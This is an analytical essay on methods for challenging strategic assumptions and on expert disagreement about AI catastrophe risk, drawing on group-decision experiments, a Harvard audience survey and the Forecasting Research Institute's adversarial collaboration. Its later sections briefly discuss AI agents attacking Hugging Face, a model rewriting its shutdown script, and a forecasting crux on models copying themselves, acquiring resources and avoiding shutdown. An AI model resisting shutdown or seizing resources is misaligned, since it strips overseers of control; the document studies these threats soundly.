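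He says his design has not been empirically validated and suggests ways to test it. For example, boards could review the same strategy with and without the red team's findings, or independent reviewers could grade the same assumptions to see whether they agree. If two competent teams graded the same assumption differently, the board would learn more about the teams than about the strategy.

AI assistants tend to agree with the people they help make decisions, so unstated assumptions enter plans unchallenged. To address this, Jain (2026) proposes premise governance in *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*. A permanent record outside the language model marks every premise as draft, contested, committed or rejected. The system blocks an important action until every premise the action depends on is committed, unless the human expert overrides the block and accepts a logged risk.

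He illustrates this with an invented physics teacher whose student scores 85 per cent on routine exercises, above the target of 80, but can't explain Newton's third law. The premise that good scores show understanding becomes contested, and the assistant proposes that the student teach the idea back before moving on. A laboratory makes a similar assumption when it takes a high score on a safety test as proof of safe behaviour.

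Jain also groups disputes by how they could be resolved. People investigate a disputed causal claim, reconsider a disputed goal, and negotiate over a disputed standard of evidence. In the argument about the eight-month lead, this would have separated the question of how large the lead was from the question of how much of it to give up.

Blocking works less well when waiting is itself a choice. The system would block all three strategies in the table, because each has load-bearing premises that are contested. The laboratories would meanwhile carry on at their own speed, which is the outcome the Pace group most wants to avoid, and the government would have reached it without examining any of the assumptions that support it. To be fair to the Pace group, the record would need an entry for doing nothing, with its own premises and their status. Jain predicts that his system would help people reach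 decisions of equal quality faster and rely on AI more appropriately, but he has not tested this. He also leaves open how to represent conflicts between stakeholders that can't be reconciled.

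## Experiments on whether structured challenge improves decisions

Researchers can test whether organised disagreement helps by giving many groups the same problem, having them discuss it in different ways, and comparing what they produce. Most of these experiments compare three methods. In dialectical inquiry, half the group proposes a plan and lists its assumptions, the other half builds an opposing plan on contrary assumptions, and the two halves debate until they agree on which assumptions to keep. SAST is a form of dialectical inquiry. In devil's advocacy, the second half criticises the plan but doesn't have to offer another. In a consensus discussion, members talk until everyone accepts a decision, and nobody is assigned to object.

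### Two plans, one plan or no assigned critic

*Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) reported a comparison that later researchers copied and argued with. Groups of business students analysed a written case and recommended a strategy, and judges rated their assumptions and recommendations. Groups using dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy did better on both than groups seeking consensus. Dialectical inquiry also produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy, but the judges did not rate its recommendations higher. Perhaps a few important assumptions are enough to improve a plan and the rest add little.

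Other experiments do not support that ranking. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex, ill-structured planning task and found the reverse. Devil's advocacy led to better assumptions, though those groups took longer to write their plans. Before 1986, Cosier found no significant overall difference between the two methods in a laboratory study that varied the context of the decision and the difficulty of the goal.

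Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, repeated the 1986 design with a computerised business game because they thought a single written case compressed the planning cycle too much and they distrusted judges' ratings. They tested sixteen groups of four students and eight groups of four managers. The dialectical groups budgeted significantly more for factories and for research and development than the devil's advocacy, consensus and control groups. Chanin and Simko interpreted this as better long-term planning. It may be, but investing more isn't in itself a better decision, and they didn't report the groups' profits. Each method also had only four student groups and two manager groups, so one group with an unusually high budget could have raised an average substantially.

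I would not trust any ranking of the two conflict methods on this evidence.

The evidence that some challenge is better than none is stronger. Charles Schwenk pooled the earlier experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk report that more than 20 years of research shows both techniques improve on expert-based approaches, in which the decision-maker receives a recommendation that nobody challenges. A minister who gets one recommended option from officials is in much the same position, so this comparison may be more useful to a government than the comparison with consensus.

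Satisfaction is a separate outcome, and the results conflict. In the 1986 study, members of consensus groups were happier with their groups, more eager to work with them again and more willing to accept the decision than members of groups that used structured challenge. Chanin and Simko used the same questionnaire and found the opposite, with participants describing the structured debate as exhilarating. Satisfaction matters because people who dislike a decision may not carry it out, but it can also come from agreeing too easily. In *Cognitive diversity and consensus in group decision making*, a study of 37 student groups, groups that ended up sharing more assumptions were more satisfied and expected the decision to be carried out more successfully, presumably whether or not those assumptions were true.

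### Can a task with a known answer test the method?

In 1981 Cosier asked whether planners had accepted dialectical inquiry prematurely. He still thought the field evidence was inconclusive, and he pointed to other findings that favoured devil's advocacy. Dialectical inquiry differs from devil's advocacy mainly in requiring an alternative course of action, so he suggested that planners might get the same benefits without one. This matters because a full rival plan for AI takes far more work than a good critique of the existing plan.

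Many of the laboratory comparisons used multiple-cue probability learning, as Schweiger and Finger (1984) noted in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*. In a typical task, a participant sees several cues, such as a company's prices and advertising budget, and predicts a number such as its sales. The participant then learns the true figure and tries again. Because the experimenter sets the relationship between cues and outcome in advance, with some chance variation, each prediction's error can be measured exactly. Schweiger and Finger called the earlier findings equivocal, and their own results suggested that the order in which people received the material might matter. Cosier had also found order effects. If the order of presentation can change the result, a small difference between two methods may be weak evidence about the methods themselves.

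Ian Mitroff and Richard Mason replied to Cosier in 1981 that a task with a known answer can't test a method made for ill-structured problems. They were right about the prediction task, because participants don't have to decide what the goal is, whose interests count or which facts are relevant. About the only assumptions to surface are the weights that participants give to the cues, and feedback will tend to correct a wrong weight whether or not anybody challenges it. A government choosing between Pace and Accelerate has to settle all three of those questions, and it gets no score after each attempt.

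But if nobody can tell which method suits an ill-structured problem best, as Mason and colleagues held, then neither a manager's success story nor Cosier's experiments can show whether dialectical inquiry works. Cosier was right that people who promote an expensive method owe their clients some evidence that it beats a cheaper one.

A researcher can avoid part of the problem by planting a known flaw in an open-ended task. Suppose a briefing on Pace says that outside checks begin in March, but an appendix shows that the first evaluators finish their training in August. The plan works only if someone else can do the checks, and the researcher can count how many groups notice this unstated assumption. There is still no right answer to whether the government should choose Pace. A planted flaw is easier to spot than one nobody has thought of, so success would be only weak evidence that a method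 works. But it would be hard to justify spending officials' time on a method that failed this test.

Researchers can recruit realistic participants more easily than they can design realistic tasks. In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) recruited fast-advancing middle managers involved in strategic planning and followed them over time. This addresses the complaint that students meeting once are nothing like a planning staff, but not Mitroff and Mason's complaint, since managers in a laboratory still don't risk losing a company.

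### Sincere and assigned dissent

Devil's advocacy assumes that an objection works equally well whether or not the person making it believes it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested this by keeping the arguments the same and changing only whether participants thought the speaker was sincere. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the set-up. Participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and saw arguments that seemed to come from other people but were all programmed by the experimenters. On the first ballot, each participant learned that two others also favoured a low award. A third person, B, either agreed or argued for a high one. Some participants believed that B meant it, while others knew that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. Afterwards participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers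 separated the participants' own ideas from paraphrases of what they had read.

The assigned advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. That is worse than no effect, because the group's members could leave the exercise more attached to their plan and believing they had tested it.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then looked at the quantity and quality of people's solutions. They also tried three versions of the devil's advocate. The group knew that the first advocate privately agreed with the assigned position and that the second disagreed, but didn't know the third's view. The sincere dissenter did better than all three. The first version's result is surprising, because the group knew that this advocate believed the argument. Being told to argue may be enough to weaken an objection, perhaps because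 listeners treat it as part of a game.

Another experiment, with 201 employees and managers in groups of three, supports the same conclusion. Groups whose members really disagreed at the start were less biased towards seeking information that supported their favourite option than groups that used devil's advocacy.

These findings create a problem for Chanin and Simko's proposal that each subgroup argue for the other's recommendations. They propose this because they doubt that companies can find people willing to contradict a plan completely, and because they want debates to be less parochial. The Pace group, for example, would present Accelerate. This might well help people understand the other side, but it would replace every sincere advocate with an assigned one. A government could gain that understanding and keep sincere advocates by having each group first explain the rival plan to the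 other group's satisfaction, then argue for its own.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

A premortem asks people to suppose a plan has already failed badly and to write down why. Gary Klein, who popularised it in 2007, has team members write their reasons alone before anyone shares them, so they can raise points they might otherwise suppress out of politeness or for political reasons. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, a thesis on the technique, explains that this matters because a project implicitly accepts any risk that nobody has identified.

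The evidence usually cited for the premortem is weaker than its reputation suggests. Collins explains in *The premortem* that Klein wrote that imagining an event had already happened made people 30 per cent better at *correctly* identifying reasons for future outcomes. In the 1989 experiments by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington that Klein cited, people produced about 30 per cent *more* reasons, but the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were good.

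Two later experiments that Collins describes come closer to testing a planning method. Veinott and colleagues (2010) had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed, known as a premortem, lowered their confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. After the students thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. These figures don't show how much confidence the plan deserved, so the premortem may have made the students temporarily underconfident in a good plan.

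Gallop and Bischoff (2016) compared the quality of the risks people found using brainstorming and the premortem. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in one of the two techniques. The teams then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. Senior faculty members scored the results without knowing which technique a team had used. A risk counted as good if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. Premortem teams found significantly more good risks and suggested better changes to the plan. They were also better at finding the unexpected, potentially catastrophic risks that planners had missed in the real project on which the exercise was based.

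Using a real project is a good way to address the dispute between Cosier and his critics, because the engineers faced a messy problem with no answer supplied, while the judges knew what had gone wrong. Researchers could do the same with an old decision about technology policy, provided that participants didn't recognise it. They can't yet do it for the choice between Pace, Accelerate and Resilience, because nobody knows how that choice will turn out.

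In a series of studies reported by Gandhi (2021), premortems reduced overconfidence but also made people more likely to blame outside causes. The studies covered predictions for basketball play-offs and fantasy football, health goals and, in a small pilot, anagrams. The three larger studies had between 615 and 937 participants each. Some participants explained an imagined failure, while others explained an imagined success, wrote a neutral reflection or did nothing. In a premortem at an AI laboratory, a team might therefore list mostly hostile regulators and reckless rivals, and few problems with the laboratory's own testing. An organiser could ask for at least one reason within the team's control.

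Asking people to think about failure doesn't always reduce overconfidence. In *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) failed to replicate a finding that students became less overconfident when they listed reasons why they might do poorly in an exam. A premortem differs from this exercise because it treats the failure as certain, but the two are similar enough that more replications of the premortem itself would be useful.

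### Scenarios or forecasts

The methods so far change how people argue, but planners can also change how uncertainty is presented to them by replacing a forecast with several scenarios. Phadnis et al. (2017) found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement, and all three used students. Two tested its effect on confidence and reached opposite conclusions. In the third, participants showed less framing bias (they were less swayed by how a choice was worded) and reported making better decisions.

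In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) measured how people's decisions differed when a computer tool presented uncertainty as scenarios or as forecasts. Participants used the tool to explore a large set of options and recommended a strategy for managing a fishery with several objectives and a very uncertain future. The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but people with scenarios significantly more often picked robust strategies, those that performed well over the full range of uncertainties. Gong and colleagues attribute this largely to the extra attention those people paid to the worst futures.

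Whether they chose *better* depends on what counts as a good choice. An early project description, Columbia University's *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, proposes measuring how often people made the "right" decision by identifying the successful adaptive strategy. That is reasonable for a designed fishery, but the right choice is harder to judge for AI, as an invented example shows. Suppose Accelerate is worth 10 points if failures are mild and nothing if they are severe, while Resilience is worth 7 either way. A forecaster who puts the chance of severe failures at 20 per cent expects 8 points from Accelerate and should choose it. Someone comparing the two scenarios side by side will probably notice the zero and choose Resilience.

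Neither has made an arithmetic mistake. Resilience has the higher expected value only if the chance of severe failures is above 30 per cent, so the choice depends on how far the government trusts its estimate of 20 per cent. If the chance could easily be 40 per cent, the scenarios have drawn attention to something important, but if good evidence supports the estimate, they have made the government too cautious. Whoever picks the scenarios also influences the choice, because showing ministers a catastrophe caused by AI will tend to favour Pace, and showing them a rival with a permanent lead will tend to favour Accelerate.

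### A public event about AI catastrophe

None of these experiments concerned AI. The nearest evidence that does is a survey conducted around a book event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 and reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a physics teacher at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience had another 13 minutes.

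The audience answered the same questions before and after. The main question was how likely AI would be to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band, and the mean, calculated from band midpoints, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most people (54) chose the same band both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

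The effect depended heavily on how much people said they already knew.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before. The fall among experts comes from just two people, so it could easily be chance. The experts' stability is more interesting, and it matches a longer exercise in which experts on AI risk barely changed their views.

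The study had no control group of similar people who answered twice but heard something else in between, so it can't show how much of the change came from the arguments. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just listened to a speaker may feel pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll, and that the audience chose to attend an event with a provocative title. The audience wasn't typical, since the median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5 per cent. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and the least persuaded may have been the first to leave. The speaker and the moderator are the paper's two authors.

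The larger shift among newcomers doesn't remove these doubts. Their opinions are less settled, so both good arguments and social pressure would move them most. Confidence also rose, especially among those who had known only a little. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs, but one would equally expect it if a fluent speaker had made a difficult subject seem simple.

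For someone choosing an AI strategy, the bigger limitation is that the survey recorded people's conclusions but not their reasons. Two people might both answer 70 per cent as they leave the hall, even though they support different strategies. One might support Pace. The other might support Accelerate because she thinks a less careful country will build the same systems anyway. The study can't distinguish them, so it shows that opinions moved but not whether anyone's assumptions became explicit.

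### What carries over to AI strategy

In AI strategy, unlike in most of these tasks, feedback comes late or never, and the experts who might judge a plan disagree. Challenge probably still produces more and better objections under these conditions, because a group can notice an unexamined premise without waiting to see how the plan turns out. The gains in accuracy on prediction tasks probably don't carry over, since participants could correct themselves after each round and a government won't get repeated attempts at pacing frontier AI. Even the field trial in *Improving Planning*, in which 52 Army cadets used either premortems or standard military plan evaluation, had short exercises in which teams soon carried out their plans.

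Judges' ratings are only partly suited to testing these methods on AI strategy. Experts from different camps can agree that a plan leaves out training for its evaluators, but they won't agree on whether "rival governments will slow down too" is a good assumption. A panel drawn from one camp would reward the groups that shared its views. A fairer test would use judges from each camp, hide which method each group had used, and publish each camp's scores separately to show whether the method raised scores from only one camp.

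AI policymakers should find it easier than most companies to benefit from sincere dissent, because many people sincerely disagree about AI policy. An official pretending to oppose Pace is a poor substitute for someone who thinks it would be a disaster. But Nemeth's dissenters had nothing to gain from winning the argument, whereas a laboratory executive who sincerely opposes Pace may also stand to lose billions from it. Listeners may discount his argument for that reason, even when he is right. The experiments give little guidance on how to treat dissent that is both sincere and self-interested.

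Premortems will probably lower confidence in an AI strategy, as they do with other plans, so officials should apply them equally to Pace, Accelerate, Resilience and leaving things as they are. If officials imagine only the failure of Pace, they will trust it less for reasons unrelated to its merits.

Ministers new to the subject may resemble the newcomers at Harvard more than the experts. If so, the first persuasive briefing they hear could shift their views more than the evidence justifies and make them more confident. A government could test this by randomizing the order in which officials hear advocates of the three strategies, then asking each official which strategy they prefer, what assumptions it depends on and what would change their mind.

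## Adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The Harvard survey recorded how far people's opinions moved but not what would have moved them further. The Forecasting Research Institute investigated this question in April and May 2023 by recruiting 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and asking them to work out together which events by 2030 would change their minds. In this method, called adversarial collaboration, each side has to describe the other's view fairly, often with a moderator present, and the two sides try to agree in advance on evidence that would bring them closer. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study and appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

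### Who took part and what they did

The study grew out of a forecasting tournament that the institute ran in 2022. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. Neither group persuaded the other much. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were meeting the arguments about extinction for the first time, while also working on a dozen other questions.

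In 2023 the institute therefore recruited fewer people and gave them more time. The eleven "skeptics" (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) came from the tournament, where they had put the risk of extinction below 1 per cent and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. To find eleven "concerned" participants, the institute began with recommendations from Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and then searched more widely. It chose AI safety researchers and knowledgeable generalists whom it expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10 per cent. Some of the skeptics disliked their label, and one said people in his camp would consider a 1 per cent risk high.

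Over eight weeks, the median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. The skeptics had extra reading on the case for concern, and most of them attended question sessions with experts from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no similar reading or sessions for the concerned group. The study was therefore a better test of whether the case for concern persuades good forecasters than of whether the skeptics' case persuades safety researchers.

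Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view on the larger question. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. The calls and an online forum produced about 250 ideas. The staff turned 33 of them into precise questions for ten-minute "flash" forecasts. They also asked participants to consider four other questions more carefully, spending about an hour on each. Some of these four reworked earlier questions.

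For every question, participants estimated how likely the event was and gave a conditional forecast, which was the chance of an AI catastrophe if the event happened. The researchers calculated what each person's forecast would have to be if the event did not happen.

### A gap that barely closed

The larger question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the world economy below a trillion dollars a year or the population below a million for at least a million years. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

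Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six gave as a reason that governments or the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected. One of the three went from 60 to 30 per cent, partly for this reason. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

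Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible explanations for the disagreement. The two groups might not have understood each other. They might expect different things to happen by 2030, or in the longer run. Or they might have different views of the world that have little to do with AI.

Misunderstanding seems to explain little of the disagreement. When participants listed the other side's best arguments at the end, their lists largely matched the other side's own. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed one exception. The skeptics' summary left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that many things would have to go *right* for humanity to survive.

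That is a large omission, because the two ways of framing the problem give very different risk estimates. If extinction requires four independent failures, each with a 30 per cent chance, the risk is below 1 per cent. If survival requires four independent successes, each with an 80 per cent chance, the risk is 59 per cent. A reasonable person could accept all these inputs without noticing that they lead to opposite conclusions. A concerned participant did describe both styles of reasoning during the project, so the skeptics had a chance to hear the point, but being able to list someone's arguments is only a modest test of understanding them.

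### How to measure a crux

To find out how much of the disagreement came from different expectations about 2030, the researchers needed a way to score a crux. Call the catastrophe U, for "ultimate question", and the possible crux C. Take a forecaster who puts U at 20 per cent, thinks C is 30 per cent likely, and would move to 28 per cent if C happened. She can't choose freely where to go if C doesn't happen. Her forecast today has to equal the average of her two possible future forecasts, weighted by how likely each is:

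20% = (30% × 28%) + (70% × *x*)

This makes *x* about 16.6 per cent. If she said she would stay at 20 per cent, she would be expecting to become more worried on average, so she should already be more worried.

Value of information (VOI) measures how far she expects the answer to move her:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C), P(U))

P(U|C) means the probability of U if C happens. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability *p* is from an old one *q*:

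KL(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

The logarithms are to base 10. The researchers chose a logarithmic measure because they thought a move from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent often means more than one from 15 to 18 per cent. For our forecaster, the move up to 28 per cent scores about 0.0080 and the move down to 16.6 per cent about 0.0017, so the VOI is about 0.0036. For readability, the institute divides the VOI by the maximum possible, which is the VOI of learning U itself. For someone at 20 per cent, that maximum is 0.217, so this crux scores 1.6 per cent of it.

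A question about a more dramatic event can be worth much less. Suppose we ask the same forecaster whether AI will kill 100,000 people by 2030. She gives this one chance in a thousand. If it happened, her forecast would rise to 60 per cent, and if it didn't, her forecast would fall to 19.96 per cent. The question is worth 0.08 per cent of the maximum, about a twentieth as much as the crux that might move her forecast by eight points. Rosenberg and colleagues list such unlikely but alarming events separately as "red flags", which is sensible, since a government needs to know what to do if one occurs.

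A question has no value if neither answer would change the forecaster's prediction. Six of the questions scored zero for the median member of each group, including whether American economic growth would average at least 4 per cent a year until 2030 and whether the United States government would require developers to test AI systems before deploying them.

These scores measure how much an answer changes a belief, not how much it affects a decision. Suppose a government would choose Pace if it thought the risk was above 10 per cent. Our forecaster ends up at 28 or 16.6 per cent, so she would advise Pace either way, and the government gains nothing from the answer. A question with even odds of moving an adviser from 9 per cent up to 11 or down to 7 would score only about half as high as a share of its maximum, but it could determine whether the government chooses Pace.

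### The expected effect on a disagreement

Value of discrimination (VOD) applies the same approach to two people. Their disagreement D is the divergence in one direction plus the divergence in the other, KL(*a*, *b*) + KL(*b*, *a*), where *a* and *b* are their forecasts of U. Then

VOD = D now − [P(C) × D if C happens + P(not C) × D if it doesn't]

The two people usually also disagree about P(C), so the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means the answer should bring them closer together, and a negative result means it should push them further apart.

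The strongest question of this kind was whether outside evaluators would find by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It was the best question for narrowing the disagreement in 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, counting its flash and hour-long versions together. The next best question was best for only seven pairs. The study's headline figure comes from a pair in the middle of the range, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael.

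| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that evaluators find the capabilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The geometric mean of their odds gives the crux a 22 per cent chance. On the logarithmic measure, their expected disagreement falls by 5.35 per cent, which Rosenberg and colleagues express as a gap narrowing from 22.7 points to about 21.5. Averaging the gaps in the table directly gives 21.7. By either calculation, the best question that 22 people could find in eight weeks would be expected to narrow the gap by about one point.

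Yael and Blake's disagreement narrows only if the evaluators find nothing. If they find the capabilities, Yael becomes much more worried and Blake's view hardly changes, so the two end up further apart than they started.

The 5 per cent figure weights Blake's and Yael's estimates of how likely the crux is equally. If I use only Yael's 31.5 per cent, the expected narrowing disappears, and if I use only Blake's 15 per cent, it rises to nearly 10 per cent. A neutral observer who trusted them equally would therefore expect the question to close 5 per cent of their gap, but neither Blake nor Yael should. For another pair, where the skeptic gave the capabilities a 1 per cent chance and the concerned participant gave them 55 per cent, the same formula gives a reduction of 23 per cent.

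### What would move each side

The most informative questions for the skeptics were largely different from those for the concerned group. The table gives each question's value to the median member of each group, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of AI extinction at 5% or more | 1.15 | 0.43 |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 0 | 2.43 |
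| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 0.00 | 2.04 |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 0.90 | 1.35 |
| Top superforecasters expect a technology capable of causing extinction by 2100 | 0.45 | 0 |

The skeptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour or lethal technology before they worried much more. The concerned group cared more about whether anyone was solving alignment. If alignment were solved in principle by 2030, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall to 2 per cent, while the median skeptic's would not change.

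Each group's most valuable question was whether people like its own members would change their minds. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not change their own views at all if those researchers became less worried. Presumably they thought the researchers might change their minds for bad reasons. A government can't do much with a crux of this kind, because it doesn't identify what would persuade the superforecasters or the researchers.

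The one question that extended beyond 2030, whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year by 2070, was more revealing. Ten participants said such growth would make them more worried about catastrophe, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference, with people from both groups on each side. Some thought an economy growing so fast must contain AI powerful enough to be dangerous, while others thought it would show that people had learned to control powerful AI. People who argue about whether AI will transform the economy may therefore agree on the forecast but draw opposite conclusions about safety, without stating the assumption that separates them.

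Another question relevant to Pace was whether countries would enforce an international pause in AI research for at least six months. Among concerned participants, the median forecast of catastrophe was 9 per cent if this happened and about 22 per cent if it didn't. Most participants seem to have forecast what the world would be like if a pause had happened, so the difference doesn't show that a pause would remove more than half the risk. A world whose governments can agree on a pause is probably safer in other ways too. Or the governments might have agreed because something had frightened them, which would push the forecast up. The study didn't include a forecast of what would happen if one government imposed a pause on an otherwise unchanged world, which is what a minister would want to know.

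### The dangerous-capabilities question in 2026

The exact wording of the top crux matters now that AI agents have begun attacking real computers. The question resolves "yes" if METR, an organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar project concludes by 31 December 2030 that state-of-the-art models can do three things:

- devise effective plans for copying themselves without direct human help;
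- obtain the physical, digital or other resources they need to operate and copy themselves;
- resist attempts to shut them down when operating "in the wild", outside a controlled environment.

The evaluators must demonstrate these abilities in real conditions or in tests that closely simulate them. In 2023 the median skeptic gave this a 1 per cent chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25 per cent.

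The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 meets part of this description. It happened in real conditions, and breaking into outside machines partly counts as acquiring resources, at least if OpenAI's agents could use those machines to keep running. But the attack doesn't by itself show that the agents could copy themselves or survive an attempt to switch them off.

Amodei's botnet would fit the wording much better, since the agents could copy themselves onto hijacked machines and would be hard to shut down. But he expected a botnet only from a more capable swarm, which suggests he did not think existing swarms could create one.

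Separate laboratory tests are also hard to match to the question. If a model rewrites the script meant to shut it down, that counts towards the third ability only if the test is realistic. One model might pass that test while another passes a test of copying itself, and it is unclear from the wording whether a single model must have all three abilities. It is also unclear whether hundreds of cooperating agents count if none of them could manage alone. The question was written in 2023, apparently without such groups in mind.

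Nobody seems to have formally resolved the question or asked the 22 participants for new forecasts. The institute could ask them now, without waiting for 2030. The median skeptic forecast a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe if the evaluators found the capabilities, ten times the original forecast, so a partial demonstration might already have changed some skeptics' forecasts. If the concerned group's 25 per cent was closer to the truth, the median skeptic stood to learn more than a hundred times as much from the question as the skeptics expected.

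Participants could still disagree about what a formal "yes" meant. A skeptic called James pointed out that models might have the abilities "only barely", that the question does not require them to harm anyone, and that the finding would probably lead people to strengthen safeguards. Some of the concerned participants would see it as good news, because evaluators would have caught the problem in time.

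### Longer horizons and different worldviews

The groups' forecasts were closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and included less extreme disasters. Its list covered AI causing extinction, the loss of half the human population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. These are the median forecasts that at least one would happen.

| Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
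|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(The rows don't add up because the median in each can come from a different person.)

Rosenberg and colleagues see evidence that the two groups differ partly over timing. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics and slow adoption. They also gave a 20 per cent chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4 per cent.

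The broader list of disasters explains as much of the narrowing as the longer period does. The concerned group's final forecast for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the skeptics', but for the broader list by 2100 it was less than five times theirs. By that ratio, the two sides agree more about the broader list than about existential catastrophe, but they agree less in percentage points, because the gap grew from about 20 to 27.

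The skeptics' 7.6 per cent may be the most useful number in the study for a government choosing a strategy. A one-in-thirteen chance of a disaster on that scale this century is a strong reason to act, even for someone who dismisses extinction. Several skeptics expected that humanity could recover from a collapse or bring dangerous systems under control. These beliefs seem to favour Resilience, while the concerned group's seem to favour Pace. Neither group was asked to choose between the strategies, so some skeptics might have supported a slowdown. One skeptic thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of AI killing most of humanity was 1 per cent or 25 per cent.

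Timing explains only part of the disagreement, because the two groups also had different starting points. The skeptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly and elaborate predictions usually fail. The concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and thought it extraordinary to expect people to remain safe alongside something smarter than themselves. They were also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments.

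Rosenberg and colleagues call these differences in worldview. One commenter on the forum objected that nobody knows whether the concerned group reasons this way about other subjects. If they trust long arguments only when the conclusion is that AI is dangerous, that would look more like special pleading. Another commenter suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory of why it will happen, while someone who expects continuity can point to the record. On this account, the difference comes from the positions people are defending, not from their temperament. A third replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that an argument's failure to persuade a group of proven forecasters is a strong sign that it is weak.

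The third commenter has a point, but the superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions that resolve within about two years, and no one has shown that their skill extends to 2100. The institute would like to have the two groups debate a different subject. That could show whether their habits of reasoning carry over, which would do more to settle the argument than another question about AI.

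### Weaknesses in the numbers

With eleven people on each side, a few individuals can determine a ranking. The researchers checked this by drawing thousands of simulated groups from the participants, and found that the order of most of the skeptics' questions was largely noise. The superforecaster question ranked above each of the others in about three-quarters of the samples. The concerned group's top few questions kept their places more consistently.

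Medians can also mislead. Rosenberg and colleagues say that a question about a pair of escalating AI disasters had little value to the skeptics because they thought the disasters so unlikely. For the hour-long version, the reported median value is 0.01 per cent of the maximum. But when I put the skeptics' median answers to that version into the formula, I get about 0.7 per cent, which would place the question near the top of their list. The median probability, the median reaction and the median value come from different people, so there may be no skeptic who holds all three.

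The groups also do not represent opinion in general. The organisers chose participants for their disagreement, so the size of the gap between the groups does not measure how divided experts or the public are.

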